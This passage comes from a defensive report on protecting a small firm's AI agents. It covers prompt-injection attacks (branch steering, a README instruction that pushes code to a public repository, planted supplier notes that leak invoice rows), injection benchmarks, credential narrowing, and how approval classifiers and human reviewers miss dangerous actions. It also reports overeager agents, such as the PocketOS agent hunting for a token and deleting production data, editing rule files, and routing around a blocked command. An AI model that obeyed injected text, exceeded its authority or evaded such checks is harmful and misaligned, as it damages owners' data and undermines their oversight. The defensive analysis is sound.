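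The drawbacks are greater still for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program that covered everything the screen might show. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. It remained vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering, in which misleading content on a page causes the quarantined model to misreport the screen, so that the agent follows a branch that suits the attacker. Data policies are hard to apply here because a click has no fixed meaning to check.

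Relaxing the checks can recover some of this usefulness, but it can also let attacks succeed. *CapLite* (2026) describes a related defence for agents built on small models. With it, the agents completed only about a quarter of ordinary tasks. When the researchers removed the component that checks the arguments of each call, the completion rate rose by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

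The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, the second coordinated the work and the third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database could not change the plans of the first two. But the coordinator put the applicants' details into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the data to an outside address as well as to the intended recipient. This resembles Gallo's objection to capabilities, because protecting each step did not protect the handoff between steps.

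Their remedy is to pass instructions and outside data between agents separately. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the new protocol. They acknowledge that the software inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss some of the indirect ways outside data can influence a value labelled as trusted.

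A design like this would suit some of the agent's work for the small firm much better than the rest. The agent can easily plan in advance how to look up an address and send a file, but to fix a bug it has to read the code and the error messages before it knows what to do. Foerster and colleagues note a similar limit when the outside text specifies the steps, as when the owner tells the agent to do whatever the accountant's email asks.

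Even perfect separation would protect only against outsiders. The privileged model still writes the plan, and it can misunderstand the owner or go further than the owner wanted. A fixed plan might have helped at PocketOS, because by Crane's account the agent looked for a token only after it hit an unexpected error. But if the planner had put the wrong volume in the original plan, CaMeL's control-flow guarantee would not have stopped the agent from deleting it.

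### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Many operators use agents without this kind of separation and rely on the model to resist injections, often with a classifier or another check in the harness. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well this works in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results.

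Trajectory Labs used the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, placing the hostile instructions in material the agent read during its task. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. In Claude Code's auto mode, the software scans the results of tool calls for hostile instructions, and a classifier checks the agent's actions. Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also tested each product in a mode with far fewer safeguards.

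| Product and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass permissions | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto-review made a large difference to Codex. The test is much weaker evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves auto mode little room for improvement. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also compatible with a low but nonzero failure rate.

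Anthropic states several limits of the test. Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models, not of a full deployment. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, which could change the Codex figures. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high.

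The attacks may matter more. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. Anthropic says this puts the tested models on an equal footing, since none had faced the attacks before. That seems reasonable for a comparison, but a determined attacker would adjust the attack to the model and harness in use. The owner of the small firm also couldn't apply the figures directly to an OpenClaw agent, even one running Opus 5, because its harness and tools would be different.

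Peters-Gill and colleagues make a similar point about their own benchmark, where no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. They warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. In March, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. The competition took place before the Trajectory Labs test, so it doesn't contradict the newer results. But participants could change a failed attack and try again, as a real attacker could by sending the firm a second email.

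## Narrowing the agent's authority and keeping controls out of its reach

The harm from a prompt injection depends on both how well the model resists it and what the agent is authorised to do, as Muruaga argues in *Bounded Agents* (2026). The small firm's owner can therefore reduce the risk without improving the model, by giving the agent less authority than their own.

Security engineers call this attenuation, and it means that whoever passes on authority can reduce it but never increase it. Agent software seldom attenuates authority by default. *Delegation Without Trust* reports that three widely used frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) have no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent can do with its credentials. Developers have to add those limits themselves. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, provide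 partial limits. The paper comes from VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, but the finding shouldn't be very controversial, since none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

### A separate account and a sandbox

The owner could start by creating a second user account on the computer and running the agent there. With ordinary file permissions, the agent can no longer open the owner's key files or browser profile, and it doesn't inherit environment variables from the owner's shell. The owner copies in the repository and only the keys the agent needs. The new account must not have administrator rights, because an administrator can read everyone else's files.

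A sandbox can restrict the agent further, for example to one directory and a short list of network addresses. This protects the owner's computer well but protects remote services much less. If the owner puts the full cloud token inside the sandbox, the agent can still delete the production database, because it only has to send a request to the cloud provider, whose machines carry out the deletion.

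The owner can't block the provider's address if the agent has work to do there. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with a GitHub token. An instruction hidden in a README file steers the agent into pushing code to a public repository. A sandbox that let the agent reach GitHub for its normal work would usually allow this push too. For remote services, the owner has to narrow the token's permissions.

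### A token that names the owner and the agent

The main standard for this is Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. In the small firm, an exchange could go like this:

1. The owner signs in and approves the agent's access. The authorization server, which issues tokens, produces a subject token that represents the owner. This token can include a field naming the agent as a party that may act for the owner.
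2. The agent authenticates with a credential of its own and obtains an actor token that represents the agent.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorization server and specifies which service it wants to use and with what scope.
4. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token. The new token names the owner as the subject and the agent as the actor.
5. The harness presents the new token to the code host, which can check and record both names.

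Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps an identity separate from the owner's. If the harness sends only the subject token, they call the result impersonation. The new token then identifies only the owner, so the code host can't distinguish the agent from the owner. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, which may limit the damage, but the log won't show whether the agent or the owner acted.

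The exchange helps only if the agent can't skip it. In one of the standard's examples, the subject token is addressed only to the authorization server. If the code host also accepted the owner's token, the agent could present that token instead of the narrower one.

The standard lets whoever runs the server decide whether to name the agent, and it doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues only suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse. Revoking the owner's original token also doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that the server has already issued in exchange for it. A short lifetime limits how long those tokens stay usable, and one of the example tokens lasts 60 seconds.

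### Authority as an intersection

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a general rule for how much authority should survive a chain of delegation. Let A₀ be the set of actions permitted to the person who starts the chain, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the sets for the agents that act in turn. The last agent's effective authority is

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

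counting only permissions that have not expired. An action has to be in every set, so adding an agent to the chain can never add an action.

This would fix the firm's problem with the contractor, who could ask the agent to do anything its cloud token allowed. Suppose the contractor may read and change the code, while the agent may also restart the product. When the contractor asks for something, the agent can use only the permissions they share, which are reading and changing code, so a request to restart the product fails, although the same request from the owner succeeds.

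The rule gives less protection against strangers. Someone who emails the firm isn't in the delegation chain, so the rule doesn't account for their lack of permissions. Tallam's architecture blocks only those injected instructions that need authority the chain lacks. As with Gallo's rule, this helps only if the owner has kept the agent's own set of permissions small.

Muruaga extends the rule with a list of forbidden combinations. A scope there has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the pairs of actions X that may not occur in the same session. Combining two scopes gives

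(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

With each delegation, software outside the agent calculates a narrower set of permissions and a longer list of prohibitions. Each delegation also passes on a budget, for example for irreversible actions, and whatever earlier agents have already used counts against it. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach therefore never grows along the chain of delegation.

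The authorization server has to compute the intersection before it issues a token and record the result as the token's scope. A service that follows the OAuth standard can't compute the intersection from the token's list of actors. Jones and colleagues require the service to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as informational only.

*Delegation Without Trust* simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with an ordinary shared token, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one. This mostly confirms that the software enforces the limits it was given, since the simulated tasks were tiny and, according to the paper, the size of the reduction depends on the size of the environment.

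Muruaga's test is more informative because it starts from the assumption that the model has already failed. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, the success rate of attempts to send data out fell from 75–100% to zero. Across the evaluation, limiting the agent to a list of the resources and actions needed for the declared task cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated data or transactions from 90.5% to 12.1%. The attacks that still succeeded probably used the same kinds of action as the task. Muruaga explicitly does not address whether a permitted action is the right one.

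### Using a key without holding it

The agent still holds the exchanged token and can normally use it any number of times until it expires. An attacker who controls the agent can do the same, or copy the token and use it elsewhere. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-ons that extend what an agent can do) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them.

Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) keeps the key away from the agent altogether. A separate program, the custodian, holds the key and uses it only for operations that the owner has authorised. Suppose the agent needs to restart the firm's product:

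1. The agent makes its usual call to the cloud provider, with a reference in place of the key. The reference identifies a key but gives no access to it.
2. Software outside the agent turns the call into a full description of the operation, o. This covers what will happen and to what, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it applies. The custodian adds a random value, r, that works only once.
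3. The owner's phone or other trusted device displays the operation. If the owner agrees, the device signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function that turns data into a short fingerprint, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label marks what the signature is for.
4. The custodian computes β again from the operation it received and checks the signature.
5. If they match, the custodian makes the call with the real key and returns only the result to the agent.

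If anyone changes the operation after the owner approves it, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. Nobody can replay an old approval either, because its random value works only once. The custodian stores the key encrypted and can decrypt it only with information supplied by the owner's approval, so a thief who copies the custodian's disk can't read the key. If the PocketOS agent had found such a reference instead of a token, it would have needed Crane's signature to delete anything.

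Signing every operation would be tedious, so SUDP also has standing grants. For a frequent, low-risk job such as reading the inbox, the owner signs once and the agent can repeat the operation until the grant expires. The agent still can't copy the key, but within the grant it again decides what to do and when, much as it would with a narrow token.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if the owner approves it, so the protection depends on the owner's screen showing every detail that affects the outcome. If the description omits which database a command will run on, for example, the owner may approve something different from what they expect. A compromised custodian could also steal the key while using it.

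### Who owns the rules, the logs and the backups

Suppose the owner writes a rule in a settings file that the agent must not delete anything. If the agent uses the owner's account, and that account can edit the file, the agent can edit it too. The agent can also erase any log or delete any backup that the account can. Adding another rule under the same account doesn't help, since the agent can change that one too.

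This matters even if the agent isn't malicious, because an overeager agent might treat a rule that blocks its task as one more configuration problem to fix. The PocketOS agent's search for a token suggests that this is plausible.

Rules, logs and backups therefore need an owner whose credentials the agent cannot use. In Muruaga's design, the policy, the approval service and the audit record are all outside the agent. Entries can be added to the audit record but not changed, and the system blocks any action it can't record.

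Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included separation of privilege in their 1975 list of principles for secure systems. The usual illustration is a lock that needs two keys, kept by different people, so that stealing one key is not enough. Drawing on their list, Tallam applies the principle to agents by forbidding dangerous combinations of permissions. But the two-key version applies more directly to backups. For instance, the agent's account could add a backup, but deleting an old one would require a second account.

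A firm run by one person can still do this. The owner needs a separate administrator account for the rules and backups, preferably on another device, and should never sign in to it where the agent runs. Its recovery address should not be the mailbox that the agent reads, because password-reset messages would arrive there. The owner may have to find the other device at midnight to change a rule that is blocking an urgent repair, but the agent could switch off any control that the owner could switch off from the agent's account.

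### What a log can show

Suppose a branch disappears while the owner and the agent are both working on the code. If they share an identity, the code host's log lists the deletion with its time and the owner's name. The network address won't show which of them deleted it, because both were using the same computer. The harness may have kept its own record of the session, but if that record is stored under the shared account, the agent could have changed it.

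If the agent uses an exchanged token, the log can record the owner as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the owner can find everything the agent did. SUDP can provide even better evidence, because a saved signature ties the owner's approval to the exact operation. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

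Separate names are useful as evidence only if the credentials are separate too. If the agent can still read the owner's personal token, an entry with only the owner's name could have come from either. *Delegation Without Trust* demonstrated a related weakness in its own software, which ties each token to the identity of the program that holds it. A stolen token worked whenever the attacker could also present that identity.

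A log with both names still doesn't show why the agent acted. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where the information came from and where it went. The code host can log that the agent deleted a branch for the owner, but it has no record of the stranger's email that prompted the deletion. To find the email, the owner needs a record of what the model read before the deletion. This record should also be kept outside the agent's account, and it will contain a lot of private mail.

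### The firm's agent before and after

Suppose the owner wants the agent to answer customers, fix bugs and keep the product running. The agent gets its own account on the computer and its own access tokens with limited permissions. It can deploy code only through an automated pipeline that runs tests first. A separate administrator account controls the pipeline and the tests.

| Where | What the agent could do before | What it can do after | Harmful actions that remain because the task needs the access |
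|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read, send and delete any mail, and change forwarding rules | Read customer mail and reply to existing customers | Promise a refund the firm can't afford, or tell one customer about another's contract |
| Repository | Delete branches, rewrite the history and change the tests | Edit its own branch and deploy changes that pass the tests | Deploy a faulty change that the tests miss, such as one that drops a digit from every invoice |
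| Cloud account | Delete databases, read all customer data and create new accounts | Read error logs and restart the product | Restart the product at a bad moment, or copy customer details from an error log into an email |
| Owner's computer | Read every file and key, and use the signed-in browser | Use files and programs in its own account | Install a malicious package while building the software |
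| Rules, logs and backups | Change or delete them | Add log entries and new backups | Deploy code that damages data, which later backups then copy |

The agent can't delete the database, destroy the backups or lock the owner out, so most of the ways it could ruin the firm in a single step are gone. The remaining risk is mostly that it does ordinary work badly, though some of those mistakes could still be very expensive. A wrong invoice sent to every customer is hard to take back, even if the owner can restore the old code in a minute.

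The owner could narrow the agent further by letting it only draft replies and propose changes. But then the owner has to send every email and deploy every fix, and safety depends on how carefully they check each one. The owner could also run two agents, one for mail and one for code. A stranger's email would then reach the coding agent only if someone or something passed it on. But the coding agent still needs to receive customers' bug reports, and a report could contain a hidden instruction.

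The mail provider may not offer tokens limited to certain folders or recipients. In that case, the firm needs a small program between the agent and the mailbox to enforce those limits, and someone has to maintain it.

### What the narrowing costs

The controls add negligible computing time. Yu and colleagues measured an extra 0.76 milliseconds per call for SUDP, but they simulated the approval device, so this excludes the time a person needs to read and sign. Muruaga's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle machine. The owner's time matters much more, because someone has to create the accounts, choose the scopes, replace expired credentials and work out why a request failed. Yu and colleagues list the burden of approvals in realistic work as an open question.

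Narrower authority also blocks legitimate work. Muruaga ran 949 combinations of tasks and injections from AgentDojo in two settings, and the agents' success at their ordinary tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one and 13.9 in the other. This is a substantial loss for an owner who bought the agent to save time, although a leaked customer database would be much worse.

Blocking an agent halfway through a task can be worse than blocking it at the start. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that has to rent a flat. It pays a holding deposit, then turns to the letting agency's own agent to submit the documents. That agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification, which the user never agreed to share. A monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit because the application wasn't completed. A person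 could have negotiated or decided to hand over the data.

Bhatia and Neuman propose that a token should also carry the authority to undo what the agent has done so far. This seems sensible where undoing is possible. For the small firm, permission to deploy a change could come with permission to restore the previous version. But they warn that easy, reliable recovery might make developers less careful about preventing errors.

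Authority can also get lost between companies. A token can carry permissions, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that a judgement about what the user wanted is hard to pass on. Suppose the firm's software estimates a high probability that a purchase matches the owner's wishes and sends that number to a supplier's agent. The supplier can accept the number unchecked or try to reconstruct it without the original conversation. The firm could send the conversation too, but that would disclose private messages to another company. Bhatia and Neuman think a bare score can be worse than none, because it looks like something the supplier could check.

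The other company may also refuse to deal with the agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who should decide whether users may let an agent operate their accounts on a platform. Platforms have good reasons to restrict agents, such as preventing fraud and protecting other users' privacy, but a veto can also protect them from competition. The paper favours a middle course in which a platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. It supports this with an economic model and illustrative simulations, not data on real disputes.

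A platform can more easily refuse an agent that identifies itself than one that signs in as the small firm's owner. If an important supplier blocks agents, the owner may be tempted to go back to sharing a login, and would lose the narrower scope and the clearer log.

### Agent identity at NIST and the IETF

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026). The topics included auditing and non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents a party from later denying what it did. Many of the paper's questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how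 to issue, update and revoke its keys.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The listing describes a project to demonstrate these methods as still planned. NIST has since released a summary of the comments. It now publishes material and takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

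Token exchange is already an approved IETF standard, but it leaves gaps that several people are trying to fill. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token, or to mark what type of actor it is. In longer chains, token exchange can record earlier actors, but it has no common rules for preserving that record or checking it from one exchange to the next. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways of doing so.

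Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than approved standards and expire after about six months unless renewed. A small firm can use token exchange today where its providers support it, but it can't assume that every provider will recognise the agent's identity or record it in the same way.

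## Approving actions one at a time, by people and by classifiers

The firm's narrowed permissions still let the agent restart the product at a bad moment or promise a refund that the firm can't afford. The owner could have the harness pause before each such action, show the proposed tool call, and execute it only if the owner agrees. The owner can then compare the action with what they want at that moment, which a permission check can't do.

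The comparison is only as good as the information in the prompt. Prompts for file edits often show the changed lines, but most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case with the least information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the source of this example, analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

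Sometimes a proposed action is harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. To spot the problem, the user would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

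### Why approval wears out

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. About 62% of users had also avoided prompts, either by using the mode that skips them all or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

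The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans doesn't settle the matter either, since a user might reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but would rarely have a preference about a command that lists files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a long record of approvals is weak evidence of what the user wants. To test whether people miss dangerous actions, researchers have to deliberately include some among the actions people review.

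### The tester study

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who were hired through a research vendor and knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

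The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and subtraction gives the other two cells of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a check by a person would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. Those 116 also seem to have been harder for the testers, who caught about 5% of them, compared with about 15% of the rest.

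The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the decline, although testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The study's main weakness is that the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code. Developers have more reason to read a command that could delete a month of their own work, and are more likely to know what it would delete. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

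### People do better in smaller studies

Two independent studies found much higher rates of blocking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven.

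In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe requests. Others saw the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a statement of what that action would do given the earlier steps, and they blocked about 76%. They took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The results were too uncertain to establish whether arranging those facts around the consequence had a different effect from listing them in chronological order.

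These results are consistent with Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. In real use, people see more prompts, the prompts are more technical, and nearly all the actions are harmless, so people have less reason to keep checking. It seems likely that people can judge an action reasonably well when they get few prompts and useful information, and that ordinary coding work doesn't meet either condition.

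Yan's study also shows that it's hard to say what counts as a mistake. 88% of the people who approved each action individually allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Yan scores this as overreach, but many of them may have been glad of the call.

Writing rules in advance didn't help. Another group in Yan's study could set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw.

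### How the classifier judges authorisation

A classifier doesn't get tired, but it has to infer what the user wants. Anthropic describes how auto mode does this:

1. Some actions never reach the classifier. The harness allows tools that only read, actions that match the user's narrower allow rules, and edits to files inside the project.
2. For anything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations, so that it can't argue for a bad action, and the results of its tool calls, which might contain an injection.
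3. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it at more length. It compares the action with a list of block rules and exceptions, and then asks whether the user authorised it.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

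The classifier's instructions treat everything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks "can we fix this?" has not authorised a fix. The PocketOS agent ran in a different product, but its actions would have fallen under at least two of the default block rules, which cover scanning for usable credentials and causing irreversible loss.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30% (using Wilson's method), so the true rate could be almost twice the reported one. The sample also includes only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged afterwards, so the classifier's performance on actions that no one noticed is unknown.

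In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't mentioned overwriting the branch's history, and someone who approved one action hasn't approved every similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each rewrite outweighed its benefits.

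The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Someone who tolerates more interruptions could therefore have a safer classifier.

By November 2026, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI, it reviews requests that the sandbox would block, such as network access, while routine actions inside the sandbox proceed without review.

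### Where independent tests of the classifier disagree

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some of the matching jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions.

There were two reasons for this. First, more than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job's entry from a file. Second, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

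Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used one model and synthetic tasks, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But the test shows that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the owner writes instructions, and small firms often give vague ones.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to a different weakness, which is that the text of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. The command "make clean" follows instructions in a file called a Makefile, and it might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 risky tasks with another company's model as the classifier, so they tested the design and not Anthropic's product. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with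 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. On a second set of tasks, which hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. It then gives a separate model a short report of what changed, and keeps the result or restores the earlier state. This reduced harm to 6.7% on the first set and 7.8% on the second. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the second set, and they didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it. For the small firm, the method would suit commands in the repository much better than emails or cloud requests, whose effects the sandbox can't reproduce or undo.

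Anthropic now gives its own classifier some facts of this kind. The classifier receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether code is going to a public or private place. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic engaged to attack the classifier, found that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after such changes.

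### Flagged sessions from real use

The closest thing to field evidence also comes from Anthropic, which had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to the use of their data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The benchmark for "serious" was deleting rows from a production database.

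This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes, and people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall even if the mode prevented nothing. The result supports the tester study but doesn't measure how much harm a particular user would avoid by switching.

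### A residual-risk sum

The owner can combine these miss rates with the agent's workload:

dangerous actions missed per day = N × d × m

Here N is the number of actions per day, d is the share of them that are dangerous, and m is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer misses. Suppose the firm's agent takes 200 actions a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, for an average of 0.2 dangerous actions a day. A reviewer who misses 86.4% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, lets one through about every six days. A classifier that misses 17% lets one through about every 29 days.

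The value of d is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it well in ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but used scenarios built to provoke it. If the 200 actions made up ten tasks, and a fifth of those tasks each contained one overeager action, d would be about one in a hundred. This is a sensible upper limit, especially since many overeager actions do little damage.

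The table shows the average time between missed dangerous actions, at 200 actions a day.

| Reviewer | Share missed | 1 in 10,000 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous | 1 in 100 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 86.4% | 58 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
| People approving each action in Yan's study | 40.4% | 124 days | 12 days | 30 hours |
| Classifier, planted commands | 11% | 454 days | 45 days | 5 days |
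| Classifier, real overeager actions | 17% | 294 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 62 days | 6 days | 15 hours |

Uncertainty about d matters more than the choice of reviewer, because d varies by a factor of a hundred across the table. The confidence interval on the 17% matters less. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, that interval puts the time between misses at 17 to 56 days.

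The classifier also makes it easier to give the agent more work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the owner responded by running five to eight times as many actions, the firm would miss as many dangerous ones as it did with a tired human reviewer, though it would also get much more work done.

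Human review takes far more time than a classifier does. Reviewing 200 prompts a day would take about 26 minutes at the pace of Yan's participants, and nearly two hours at the pace of the people who saw the fuller display in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate applied, the classifier would wrongly block about one safe action a day.

The calculation counts misses but not how much harm each one does. One miss might waste five minutes of the owner's time and another might leak the customer list, so the narrower permissions are still worth having, whether a person or a classifier reviews the actions. The calculation also treats the dangerous actions as a random sample, but an attacker would look for the ones the reviewer tends to miss.

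### What the owner should still review

The evidence is fairly good that a classifier like Anthropic's beats a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts. The evidence on whether it beats a careful person who knows the system is much weaker, because nobody has tested the two side by side on real work. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

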